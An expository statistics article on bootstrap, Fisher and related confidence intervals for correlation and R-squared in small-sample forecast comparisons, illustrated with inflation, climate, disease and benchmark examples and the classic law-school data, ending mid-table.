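# Bootstrap confidence intervals for correlation and R-squared in small-sample forecast comparisons

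## What a forecast score from a small sample can tell you

Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with outcomes and summarizes how well they match in a single number. Two common choices are the correlation between forecasts and outcomes and R-squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. Both are calculated from a sample, so they have sampling error, and a different set of months would have given different values. With a dozen to a few dozen forecasts, this error is often larger than the difference between the models being compared. A confidence interval quantifies the error, and the bootstrap is a general way to get one by recomputing the score on many resampled versions of the data.

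Suppose an economics team runs two models of monthly inflation for a year and compares each model's 12 forecasts with the published figures. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.60 for model A and 0.45 for model B. The team reports that A is the better model and recommends dropping B. It calculated the correlations correctly, but it can't judge from them alone whether A would still lead after another 12 months.

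Published comparisons often look like this. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of time series prediction models for hemorrhagic fever*, scored four models of a rodent-borne disease on the 12 months of 2023, separately for four Chinese cities. The differences between models were not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, even though the R-squared values in Weinan, at 0.889, 0.855, 0.843 and 0.776, appeared to rank the models clearly. The researchers therefore present their rankings as description only.

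Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that an average score is only an estimate of a population quantity, and that the forecasting literature usually omits confidence intervals for it. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) reports that two public forecasting leaderboards attach intervals to their entries, but that no board publishes the smallest difference its datasets can detect.

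Small samples usually result from limited data rather than carelessness. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on nowcasting, the estimation of an economic indicator shortly before its official release. The models may have memorised past values in training, so only unreleased figures make a fair test, and the important indicators are released monthly or quarterly. The main evaluation covered November 2025 to March 2026, so it had at most five values for any monthly indicator.

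Computing time and the length of the observational record limit sample sizes in climate science. Because of these limits, Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017) had 17 summers of temperature forecasts in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) uses two and a half years of forecasts for one of its comparisons between machine-learning and physical weather models, and says robust conclusions are hard to draw from so few forecasts.

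### Pearson, Spearman and R-squared

Write f₁, …, fₙ for the forecasts and y₁, …, yₙ for the outcomes, with averages f̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two series follow a straight line:

r = Σ(fₜ − f̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(fₜ − f̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

The numerator is large and positive when above-average forecasts are paired with above-average outcomes. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

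The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. Replace the lowest forecast by 1, the next by 2 and so on, do the same for the outcomes, and compute Pearson's r on the ranks. Without ties this reduces to

r_s = 1 − 6Σdₜ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dₜ is the gap between the forecast's rank and the outcome's rank in month t. Only the order matters here, so a single extreme month has less pull than it has on Pearson's r.

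R-squared, in its simplest form, compares the model's squared errors with those of a baseline that gives the average outcome every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(yₜ − fₜ)² / Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one goes negative. (Other baselines give other versions of R-squared, sometimes with very different values.)

These scores can differ widely for the same forecasts. Suppose inflation in four months is 1, 2, 3 and 4%, and a model forecasts 3, 4, 5 and 6%. Both correlations equal 1 because the forecasts rise exactly in step with the outcomes. But the squared errors add up to 16, compared with 5 for the baseline, so R-squared is −2.2. Correlation is unaffected by a constant bias or by swings that are too wide or too narrow by a fixed proportion.

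People often call the square of r the "variance explained". Siegert and colleagues note that the squared correlation is the skill the forecasts would have after being recalibrated with a best-fitting straight line. A model with r = 0.6 would explain 36% of the variance after this recalibration, but its raw forecasts may do far worse.

### The sample score and the true score

The team's 0.60 is a point estimate computed from 12 months of data. The team wants to know the true score, which is the correlation that model A would show over an endless run of months from the same process. Nobody ever observes the true score, but scores from different 12-month samples would scatter around it.

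Correlations from small samples vary widely. Suppose both of the team's models have a true correlation of 0.5, so neither is better. With 12 independent months and normally distributed data, 95% of sample correlations would fall between about −0.10 and 0.83. Chance alone could easily produce 0.60 for one model and 0.45 for the other.

A confidence interval works in the opposite direction, from the sample back to the true score. It is a range produced by a fixed procedure, and "95%" means that, over many repeated samples, 95% of the ranges the procedure produces should contain the true score. The share that actually do is the procedure's coverage. If a method is labelled 95% but only 80% of its ranges contain the true score, its coverage is 80% and its intervals are misleading. The 95% is often misread as the probability that the true score lies inside one particular interval, an interpretation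 that Siegert and colleagues explicitly reject.

The difficulty is that the team has one sample and cannot watch the score vary over repeated ones. The bootstrap gets round this by letting the sample stand in for the population. For the 12 months it goes as follows:

1. Treat each month's forecast and outcome as one pair, and draw 12 pairs at random from the original 12, putting each back after drawing it. Some pairs turn up two or three times and others not at all. On average fewer than eight different months appear.
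2. Compute the correlation of the 12 drawn pairs.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and keep every result.
4. Read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. They are the ends of the simplest 95% bootstrap interval; more refined versions exist.

*Backbone Fragility and the Local Search Cost Peak* (2011), a paper on search algorithms, summarizes the reasoning behind the bootstrap: if the original pairs are representative of the whole population, drawing from them is just like drawing from the population. That condition is hard to meet with only 12 months of data. For example, if none of those months fell in a recession, none of the resamples will include a recession month.

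### The Fisher interval

For the Pearson correlation there is also a formula, which needs only r and n. It makes a useful yardstick before anyone runs a bootstrap. The difficulty it solves is that r cannot exceed 1, so sample correlations pile up on one side when the true value is high. The statistician R. A. Fisher's transformation,

z = atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

stretches the scale near the ends. On the new scale the sampling distribution is close to normal, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation is. The recipe, which *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) sets out along with its rivals, is to build an ordinary normal interval for z and convert the ends back:

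tanh(atanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

For model A, r = 0.6 and n = 12, so z = atanh(0.6) = 0.693, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96/√9 = 0.653. The interval for z runs from 0.040 to 1.346, which converts back to 0.04 to 0.87 for r. The table repeats the calculation for larger samples with the same r. Its last column gives the correlation a model must exceed at each sample size for its 95% interval to exclude zero.

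| Forecasts (n) | 95% interval for r = 0.6 | Limits squared | r needed to exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 to 0.87 | 0.2% to 76% | 0.57 |
| 24 | 0.26 to 0.81 | 7% to 65% | 0.40 |
| 60 | 0.41 to 0.74 | 17% to 55% | 0.25 |

With 12 forecasts, an estimate of "36% of variance explained" is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about three quarters. With five years of monthly data, the range is still 17% to 55%. Halving the interval's width on the z scale requires quadrupling n − 3, so the team would need 39 months instead of 12.

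Model B's interval, by the same formula, is −0.17 to 0.81, which overlaps heavily with A's. Comparing the models requires an interval for the difference between their scores, not just a check for overlap, because both models forecast the same 12 months and some of the same luck affected both scores. Siegert and colleagues calculated such an interval for two versions of a climate model that forecast average summer temperature in central Europe from 1993 to 2009. One version started each forecast from average land-surface conditions, such as soil moisture and snow, and the other from the actual conditions of that year. Their correlations with observed temperature were 0.56 (interval 0.11 to 0.82) and 0.80 (0.52 to 0.92). The difference was 0.24, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.65 after allowing for the similarity of the two sets of forecasts. The results from these 17 summers were therefore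 compatible with the realistic starting conditions causing anything from a slight loss of skill to a very large gain.

An abstract may report a smaller gap as an improvement. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (Antonio, Strommen and Christensen, 2025) compares GenCast, a machine-learning weather model, with SEAS5, the physics-based seasonal system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. One target was the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure contrast between the Azores and Iceland that affects European winter weather. For forecasts started each November from 2004 to 2024, the correlation was 0.37 for GenCast and 0.25 for SEAS5, and the abstract lists the higher correlation among GenCast's improvements.

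With 21 winters, the Fisher intervals are about −0.07 to 0.69 for GenCast and −0.20 to 0.62 for SEAS5. Antonio and colleagues report that GenCast's correlation is significant at the 5% level and SEAS5's is not. But the one-sided test they describe has a threshold of about 0.37 for this sample size, which GenCast only just reaches. Two correlations can fall on opposite sides of a threshold without differing significantly. The result is weak evidence that GenCast predicts the oscillation better, and a reason to run forecasts for more winters.

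Zhao and colleagues were more cautious about a narrow lead. Their score is related to R-squared, and the consensus of professional economists scores zero on it. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score in the panel, +0.004, which they call a tie. In a later two-month test, a version of Anthropic's Claude scored −0.055 with a financial-analysis plug-in and −0.080 without it. The confidence interval for the difference included zero, and they report no significant gain.

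### Where the assumptions fail

The figures in the table hold if each forecast-outcome pair is independent of the others, the pairs come from a joint normal distribution, and nobody picked the model or the period because the score looked good. Real forecast comparisons break each of these conditions.

Independence is the first assumption to fail in most monthly series. High inflation this month makes high inflation next month likely, so 12 consecutive months hold less information than 12 unrelated ones, and the formula gives an interval that is too narrow. In a macroeconomic example from Pohle and colleagues, allowing for dependence over time roughly doubled the width of the intervals. The simple bootstrap described above has the same weakness because it draws months one at a time. Siegert and colleagues, however, found almost no dependence between successive summers in their data.

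The normality assumption is just as doubtful. In Fan and colleagues' disease data, case counts in November and December are about 6 to 14 times those in February to May. A couple of peak months therefore contribute most of the sums used to calculate r and R-squared, and a model that predicts those months accurately will score well almost regardless of how it does in the other months. With strongly skewed or heavy-tailed data, the coverage of a nominal 95% Fisher interval can drop to about two thirds, and a larger sample does not always help.

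Extreme values affect ranks less, which is one argument for Spearman. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) applies the Fisher transformation to rank correlations and finds that it improves small-sample intervals when the true value is near −1 or 1. It uses its own variance estimates, however, so the Pearson standard error, 1/√(n − 3), should not be carried over unchanged.

Selection causes a different problem. The formula applies to a model chosen before anyone has seen the scores. If the inflation team had tried ten versions of model A and reported the best, part of its 0.60 would have come from a lucky year. A score selected this way is too high on average, so an interval centred on it is in the wrong place, however wide it is. The same bias arises when a team tries several evaluation periods and reports the one in which its model scores best.

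## Deciding what to resample

The bootstrap in the inflation example resamples months, so the width of its interval reflects only the uncertainty from which 12 months the team happened to observe. Everything else stays the same in every resample, including the country, the choice of models and the coefficients the team estimated beforehand. The team can't use this interval to decide whether to recommend model A for other countries, however many months it is based on.

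The table lists the usual resampling units, meaning the things that the bootstrap draws with replacement.

| Unit drawn | The interval allows for a different set of | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Time points | months or years from the same process | the series and the fitted model |
| Whole series or tasks | series or tasks of the same kind | the period and the fitted model |
| Events | storms, outbreaks or similar episodes | the models and the background conditions of the period |
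| Forecast questions | questions from the same source | the models |
| Models | models like those in the panel | the questions and their outcomes |
| Training runs | runs of the same training recipe | the recipe and the test data |

When the aim is to compare models, each unit drawn should include every model's result on it, so that an easy or hard draw affects all the models together. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this for SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark with 500 tasks, by keeping the results of all 173 leaderboard models with each task they draw. They place 13 models in the leading tier. This result accounts for variation in which tasks are drawn, but applies only to those 173 models.

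### Observations that share their luck

Forecasts of overlapping periods break the simple bootstrap's assumption of independence. Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events*, compared two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, with two physics-based systems. They scored rainfall forecasts for atmospheric rivers, the long, narrow bands of water vapour behind many extreme rainstorms. Each score covers a 24-hour window, and a new window starts every six hours, so consecutive windows share 18 hours. The global data contain 46,140 windows but only 3,564 events, or about 13 windows per event.

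For each of 5,000 resamples, the researchers drew 3,564 events with replacement, kept all of each event's windows and recalculated the average score. If the windows within an event were exact copies and all events were equally long, drawing single windows instead of whole events would make the interval too narrow by a factor of √13, or about 3.6.

The event-level intervals were still narrow compared with the differences between the two kinds of model. One day ahead, the AI models' forecasts had correlations above 0.70 with observed rainfall, while those of the physics-based systems were below about 0.13. The intervals account for variation between storms but not between years. The data run only from April 2021 to December 2024, and storms in the same winter may share large-scale conditions that another winter would not have.

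Survey statisticians have a formula for the information lost to grouping, called the design effect. Suppose each group contains m observations, and a share ρ of the variance lies between groups rather than within them. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent observations by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this formula on language-model benchmarks. In one of them, GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template, ρ was about 0.74. For 100 problems from 10 templates, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7. The effective sample size is therefore about 13, meaning that the 100 problems carry as much information as about 13 independent ones. The 95% intervals that ignored the templates had only 51% coverage.

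Drawing whole templates raised coverage to 85%, which is still too low, because 10 templates are too few to show how much templates vary. The problem was worse on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. Drawing whole repositories gave 53% coverage when the 40 tasks came from two repositories, and zero when they all came from one, because every resample was then identical and the interval had no width.

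A forecaster with a hundred monthly forecasts but only two recessions has the same difficulty making claims about recessions. Qiu used other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, to estimate the variation between sources, and widened the simple interval accordingly. For the plain success rate, this restored coverage on the concentrated samples to between 93% and 98%.

### When the models are the sample

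Most comparisons estimate how a fixed set of models would do on other outcomes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, needed to hold the outcomes fixed and vary the models, because they were studying whether more capable language models make better forecasts. Each data point is one model's score on a general capability index paired with its average forecasting score.

In one test, models read a report on the state of a computer strategy game and gave probability distributions for later values, such as the size of a civilization's treasury. The researchers scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome. More capable models tended to be more accurate at the shortest horizon (Spearman correlation between capability and accuracy of 0.67) but less accurate at the longest (−0.42).

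The longest horizon had about 330 questions and 28 models, or about 9,240 scored forecasts, but the correlation is calculated from only 28 points, one per model. Merrill and colleagues resampled the models with replacement 10,000 times while holding the questions fixed, and obtained an interval of −0.72 to −0.02. They used the same method throughout and report panels of 26 to 29 models.

This interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of questions. Among the paper's smaller data sets, a test on 12 episodes of hyperinflation gave a correlation of −0.59 with an interval of −0.82 to −0.25, and a test on 50 simulated epidemics gave −0.62 with an interval of −0.83 to −0.26. The intervals are equally wide, although the epidemic test had about four times as many series, because the bootstrap never resamples the series. The researchers acknowledge that having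 so few episodes makes the hyperinflation result noisier, and they describe that result as directional.

The 28 models are also not independent draws. Two of the Mistral entries are the same model under different names, two of xAI's differ only in a setting that turns reasoning on or off, and three of OpenAI's are different sizes of one release. The bootstrap counts each near-copy as a separate draw even though it adds almost no information, so the interval will tend to be too narrow.

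Merrill and colleagues checked this by grouping the 28 models into 16 release lineages and keeping one model from each. The correlation was −0.68 with the most capable member of each lineage and −0.55 with the least capable. It was negative in all 10,000 random selections of one model per lineage, and 90% of the values lay between −0.76 and −0.46. That range is not a confidence interval, because every selection includes the same 16 lineages. Resampling whole lineages with replacement would produce one. The researchers also left out each company in turn. The correlation stayed negative, between −0.35 and −0.53, but was no longer significant at the 5% level when either Google or OpenAI was left out. The evidence that the relationship is negative is fairly good, but its strength remains uncertain.

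Within a single company there are too few models for the usual approximations. A resample of five models contains, on average, only 3.4 different ones. For groups of 10 or fewer, the researchers therefore report permutation tests, which work as follows:

1. Assume that capability and forecasting score are unrelated, so any pairing of the two was equally likely.
2. Compute the correlation for every possible pairing, or for a large random selection of pairings.
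3. Find the share of pairings with a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. This share is the p-value.

For OpenAI's 10 models, the correlation was −0.80 and the p-value was 0.008. Anthropic's five models had a similar correlation, −0.82, but a p-value of 0.13. The paper calls 0.13 the lowest possible p-value for five models, but its own formula gives a minimum of 2/120, or about 0.017. The Anthropic result is inconclusive. A permutation test gives no interval, so it can't show how strong or weak the true relationship might be.

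The best unit to resample can differ within one study. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the results of language-model training runs, and compares pairs of forecasters on the questions both answered. It resamples whole lineages for its pretraining and fine-tuning questions, and single runs for its reinforcement-learning questions.

### Finished forecasts or refitted models

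All the bootstraps so far resample finished forecasts and treat the fitted model as fixed. This suits a team that has already estimated model A and plans to use it unchanged. But if the team makes the broader claim that this type of model predicts inflation well, the coefficients are also a source of sampling variation, because a different history would have produced different ones.

Lunde and Shalizi (2017), in *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series*, include that luck by refitting the model in every resample:

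1. Fit the model to the observed series and calculate its average error on that same series. This training error is usually too optimistic.
2. Build an artificial training series and an artificial test series by drawing runs of consecutive observations.
3. Refit the model on the artificial training series. Record how much larger its error is on the test series than on the training series.
4. Repeat many times, take the 95th percentile of these gaps and add it to the training error from step 1.

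The result is an upper bound on the model's long-run forecast error. Lunde and Shalizi proved that the method works in large samples if, among other conditions, the process is stable and the model's estimates respond smoothly to the data. Autoregressions, which predict the next value from the last few, qualify even if they are the wrong model for the process.

In simulations with series of up to 1,000 observations, coverage was close to the intended level even for short series when the data came from a simple linear process. But for a process with bursts of volatility and one that switched between regimes, coverage was poor in short series and reached the intended level only by 1,000 observations. Refitting addresses a broader question than resampling finished forecasts does, but a few dozen months of data may not be enough to answer it.

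Refitting a large machine-learning model means training it again, which often takes too much computation to do thousands of times. Researchers usually train each model once or a few times and resample the test results. In *Mix, Don't Pick*, Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) trained two small forecasting models on different mixtures of real and artificial time series. They compared the mixtures by resampling 97 tasks, each a combination of a data set and a horizon. They state that the intervals measure uncertainty over tasks, not over training runs.

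One of their comparisons shows the difference this makes. For the model Chronos-T5-Mini, training on half real and half artificial data beat training on a mixture with one quarter real data, and the interval for the reduction in CRPS ran from 0.1% to 2.9%. The researchers had trained each version three times from different random starting points and pooled the results, so the bootstrap drew from 291 pairs. These pairs came from only 97 tasks, so they were not independent. The average scores were 0.772 and 0.780, with standard deviations between runs of 0.016 and 0.010. Variation between training runs alone gives the difference of 0.008 a standard error of about 0.011, so another three runs of each could easily put the other mixture ahead.

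### A ranking that depended on what was scored

The choice of unit can also change the point estimate. Islam and Mohammed (2026) studied this in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, using data from their employer, Field Nation, from January 2021 to July 2026. Field Nation runs an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians, and it forecasts the value of completed work each month. Its production method takes the figure for the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum. Islam and Mohammed compared this method with 24 others, from simple averages to large pretrained models.

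The forecasts were scored in two ways, once on the market total and once on each customer separately, using the same data, period and six-month horizon. A forecast origin in the table is a date from which the methods forecast the following six months.

| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 1,887 |
| Forecast origins | 22 | 8 |
| Rank of the production method | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
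| Methods significantly better | 0 | 19 |
| Errors pooled in the significance test | 126 | 66,068 |

The two columns also use different lists of methods, origins and error measures. Islam and Mohammed therefore repeated the comparison with the same 19 methods and the same eight origins. The production method again came 2nd on the total, and 17th on individual customers. It moved up to 1st on the total when they switched to the error measure used for customers. Weighting customers by their volume of business raised it only from 23rd to 20th among the 25 methods.

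Customers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the total. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, compared with 32% for the median customer. Almost any method can follow the smooth total, but good methods do better than bad ones on the irregular customer series. When the researchers split the customers into 5, 25, 125 and 625 groups, the production method fell from 5th of 19 by average rank on the total to 12th, 14th, 16th and 17th.

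No interval around the market-total result could have shown this, because accuracy on the total and accuracy on a typical customer are different quantities. A finance department planning company revenue needs the first, and an account manager needs the second.

The number of pooled errors matters for a separate reason. The researchers used the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test of whether two methods' average errors differ. With independent errors of similar spread, going from 126 to 66,068 would let the test detect differences about 23 times smaller. But errors for different customers in the same month are not independent, since one drop in demand can affect thousands of them. Islam and Mohammed made three checks for dependence:

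- They averaged the error differences across customers within each calendar month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods that had beaten the production method remained significantly better.
- A separate test of all the methods' ranks treated up to eight origins per customer as independent. Keeping one random origin per customer widened the rank difference needed for significance from 0.37 to 0.92, but the order of the methods barely changed.
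- They drew customers with replacement 2,000 times. The production method came exactly 23rd in 1,992 of the resamples and never moved by more than one place.

Averaging by month is the most demanding check because it reduces 66,068 errors to 25 observations, and the result still holds. However, none of the checks uses data from a different period, and the customer scores cover only about two years.

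Public data support the general pattern. On Walmart sales, a method of the same design ranked first of seven on the total but last on about 30,000 individual product series, where all six other methods were significantly better. On Australian tourism data, whose individual series are much smoother, it also ranked first on the total and last on the individual series, but only one other method was significantly better.

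### Choosing the unit from the claim

The choice is easiest to make before computing any scores:

1. Write down the claim and identify what would be new if someone tested it again: later months, other customers, other models or a fresh training run. That is the unit to draw.
2. Score the forecasts at the level of the claim. A claim about customers needs customer-level scores, even if the total is easier to forecast.
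3. Look for units that share their luck, such as windows from one storm or versions of one model, and draw them as a group. If many series share the same months, a claim about future months calls for drawing each month with all its series.
4. Count the groups. With ten or fewer, a bootstrap interval is likely to be too narrow. Estimate the variation between groups from earlier data, or restrict the claim to the groups at hand.
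5. Refit the model in each resample if the claim is about the method and refitting is affordable. Otherwise, state that the interval applies to the model as fitted.
6. If the claim generalizes in two directions, for instance to other models and other questions, draw both in each resample.

To assess the claim that model A will beat model B in this country next year, the inflation team would resample months, keeping both models' finished forecasts for each month together and allowing for dependence between neighbouring months. The claim that model A is better for inflation in general would require data from other countries, because resampling one country's data cannot produce an interval for that claim.

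## Computing a bootstrap interval for a correlation

After deciding to draw months, the inflation team has to turn several thousand resampled correlations into the two limits of a confidence interval. Several formulas do this, and they give different results in small samples. In the example below, the same 1,000 resamples of 15 observations give a lower limit of 0.59 by one formula and −0.17 by another. All the formulas assume independent pairs, so the team would have to change how it draws months before using any of them.

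### Resampling 15 law schools

The standard teaching example comes from *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* (Efron and Gong, 1983). For each of 15 American law schools, it uses the average admission-test score and average undergraduate grade of the students who entered in 1973. The Pearson correlation between the two is 0.776. The arithmetic is the same for forecasts, with the test score standing for the forecast and the grade for the outcome. The correlation in the full population is also known, which is never the case for forecasters. The 15 schools are a sample from a list of 82, and *law82* (2019), the documentation for the full list, gives a correlation of 0.760 for all of them.

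The resampling follows the same steps as for the 12 months of inflation. B is the number of resamples, r* is the correlation in each resample, and r*(2.5%) and r*(97.5%) are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the r* values. With B = 10,000, these are the 250th value from the bottom and the 250th from the top. Each draw must take a forecast together with its outcome, because drawing them separately would destroy the relation that the correlation measures. If all the drawn forecasts or all the drawn outcomes are identical, r* is undefined, and the analyst draws a new resample and counts how often this happens.

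*Bootstrap*, a worked example in the statistical language R, resamples the law-school data 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resampled correlations lie between 0.501 and 0.961. This range extends further below the original correlation of 0.776 than above it, because no correlation can exceed 1. The formulas for a bootstrap interval differ mainly in how they handle this asymmetry.

### The percentile and basic intervals

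The percentile interval is the simplest:

r*(2.5%) to r*(97.5%)

The percentile interval applies no corrections, but it always stays between −1 and 1. Its main weakness in small samples is that it is too narrow. The reason is easiest to see for the mean of 12 normally distributed values. The bootstrap spread is too small by a factor of √(11/12), because the resamples vary around the sample mean rather than the true mean. The percentile interval also makes no allowance for estimating the spread from so few values, whereas the t-interval does, by using a multiplier of 2.20 instead of 1.96. Together these make the percentile interval about 15% shorter than the t-interval and reduce its coverage from 95% to about 91%.

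The basic interval starts from an analogy. In the resampling, the original r takes the place of the true correlation and r* takes the place of the sample correlation. If r* can easily come out 0.184 above r, then r could easily have come out 0.184 above the true value, so the lower limit should be 0.184 below r. The same reasoning puts the upper limit 0.275 above r. In general the interval is

2r − r*(97.5%) to 2r − r*(2.5%)

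For the law schools, the basic interval runs from 0.59 to 1.05, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The interval's correction for bias assumes that the error has the same distribution whatever the true correlation is. Correlations violate this assumption because estimates scatter much less when the true value is near 1 than when it is near 0. At small n, the basic interval also puts the long tail on the wrong side.

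### The studentized interval

One remedy is to measure each resampled error in units of its own standard error. Suppose s is the standard error of r, and s* is the standard error recalculated in each resample. For every resample, compute

t* = (r* − r)/s*

and form the interval

r − t*(97.5%) × s to r − t*(2.5%) × s

The bootstrap-t interval is the bootstrap version of the t-interval. It corrects for uncertainty in the estimated standard error of the correlation and for how that standard error changes with the correlation. The standard error in each resample is commonly computed as s = (1 − r²)/√(n − 1), but it can also be estimated with an inner bootstrap within the resample.

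The trouble comes from dividing by s*, the standard error of the resample. At the 97.5th percentile of the law-school resamples, r* is 0.961 and its standard error is only 0.021, about a fifth of the original 0.106. So t* is 0.184/0.021, or about 9, and the lower limit is 0.776 − 9 × 0.106, or about −0.17. The limit falls below zero because a few resamples happen to lie close to a straight line. Estimating s* with an inner bootstrap does not avoid this. One run on these data, with 999 resamples and 25 inner resamples for each, gave a 90% interval of about −0.03 to 0.94.

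Applying Fisher's transformation, atanh(r), to the correlations first improves the studentized interval considerably. The standard error of atanh(r) hardly depends on the correlation, so no resample has a tiny denominator. Converting the limits back to correlations gives a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.91, and limits computed this way always lie between -1 and 1. This is the better way to compute a studentized interval for a correlation from 10 or 20 pairs, although the interval will still be wide.

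### The BCa interval

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval keeps the sorted list of r* but reads it at different percentiles. It needs two numbers. The first, z₀, measures whether the resampled correlations are centred on r:

z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of the r* values below r)

Here Φ converts a point on the standard normal curve into the share of the curve below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. If exactly half the resampled correlations are below r, z₀ is zero. The second number, a, is called the acceleration, and it describes how quickly the standard error changes as the true correlation changes. To estimate it, leave out each pair in turn, call the resulting correlations r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎ and their average r̄, and compute

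a = Σ(r̄ − r₍ᵢ₎)³ / (6 × [Σ(r̄ − r₍ᵢ₎)²]^(3/2))

The two limits are then the values of r* at these positions in the sorted list:

lower position = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)))

upper position = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ + 1.96)))

When both numbers are zero, the positions are 2.5% and 97.5% and the result is the percentile interval.

For the law schools, a is −0.076. Even if z₀ were zero, this would move the positions from 2.5% and 97.5% to about 1.1% and 95.6%. The published BCa limits, 0.358 and 0.940, are lower than the resampled correlations at those positions, which means that more than half of the resampled correlations were above the sample correlation of 0.776.

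The leave-one-out correlations show the weakness at small n. Leaving out School 1, which has a fairly low test score (576) and the third-highest grade average (3.39), gives 0.893, while leaving out any of the other 14 schools gives a value between 0.73 and 0.82. Without School 1's term in the numerator, the acceleration a would be positive instead of negative. The lower limit is also fragile because it is at the 1.1% position, roughly the 11th smallest of 1,000 values, and the R output includes a warning that some BCa intervals may be unstable.

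The table compares the 95% intervals. The basic and studentized limits can be calculated directly from the published percentile limits, and the Fisher limits can be calculated from r and n alone.

| Interval | 95% limits | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher formula | 0.44 to 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Percentile | 0.50 to 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Basic | 0.59 to 1.05 | 0.46 |
| BCa | 0.36 to 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Studentized | −0.17 to 0.92 | 1.10 |
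| Studentized after Fisher's transformation | 0.12 to 0.91 | 0.79 |

All six intervals contain the true correlation of 0.760, so this sample can't show which formula is best. To find out, researchers have to choose a true correlation, simulate thousands of samples and count how often each formula's interval contains it.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

*The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) does this for discrete data, such as counts and ratings. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals when the true correlation is 0.25. It shows one of two versions of BCa, and the other's coverage is at most one percentage point better.

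| Pairs (n) | Basic | Percentile | BCa | Studentized | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.0% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 82.7% | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| 50 | 88.2% | 92.6% | 91.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 89.4% | 91.2% | 90.9% | 91.1% | 91.5% |

The basic interval is clearly the worst at 10 pairs. The studentized interval's high coverage is worthless at this sample size because its average length is more than 2, and the whole range of possible correlations, from −1 to 1, has a length of 2. The BCa and Fisher intervals are both about 1.2 long, which reflects the real uncertainty but is not very informative either.

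Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty*, tested intervals for the correlation on still smaller samples. They drew normally distributed pairs with a true correlation of about 0.35, using sample sizes from 4 to 256 and 10,000 samples of each size. With four pairs, every bootstrap method failed because some resamples had no variation. The double bootstrap, which resamples each resample to recalibrate the percentile positions, was the best method for correlations overall, but with eight pairs the Fisher interval was clearly more accurate at every confidence level they tried. From 16 pairs on, the Fisher interval no longer had a clear advantage.

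Zrimšek and Štrumbelj also checked each limit separately against a strict accuracy target. For correlation, BCa missed the target in 43% of the tests, the percentile interval in 70%, the basic in 77% and the studentized in 80%. Testing the limits separately is more demanding than counting how often the interval contains the true value, because in that count a lower limit that is too low can offset an upper limit that is too low.

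In *A bigger simulation of bootstrap confidence interval variations*, Pustejovsky (2025) found that the BCa interval generally had worse coverage than the plain percentile interval, even in the larger samples, although statistical theory predicts that BCa's coverage should approach 95% faster as samples grow. He generated pairs from a bivariate t distribution, which is symmetric like the normal but has heavier tails. He tested 200 combinations of tail weight, true correlation (0 to 0.8) and sample size (10 to 100), with 4,000 samples for each. The percentile interval's coverage was also too low at small n, but it improved steadily as n increased.

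Pustejovsky is not sure why BCa did so badly, but suggests that the leave-one-out estimate of a may be the cause. That is plausible, because in the law-school data a single observation determined the estimate's sign. His studentized intervals had close to 95% coverage at all sample sizes, but at n = 10 they were again extremely wide.

Skewed data, which are common in forecasting, are a harder test. DelosReyes and Padilla (2021), in *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap*, ran 1,518 conditions with true correlations from 0 to 0.5, using 1,000 samples per condition and 2,000 resamples per sample. They counted coverage between 92.5% and 97.5% as acceptable. Coverage was usually acceptable if one of the two variables was normal. When both had the same skewed distribution, coverage depended on how skewed that distribution was. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution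 and 2 for an exponential one. The table gives the greatest skewness at which each interval had acceptable coverage.

| Pairs (n) | Fisher | Percentile | BCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.41 | none | 0.85 |
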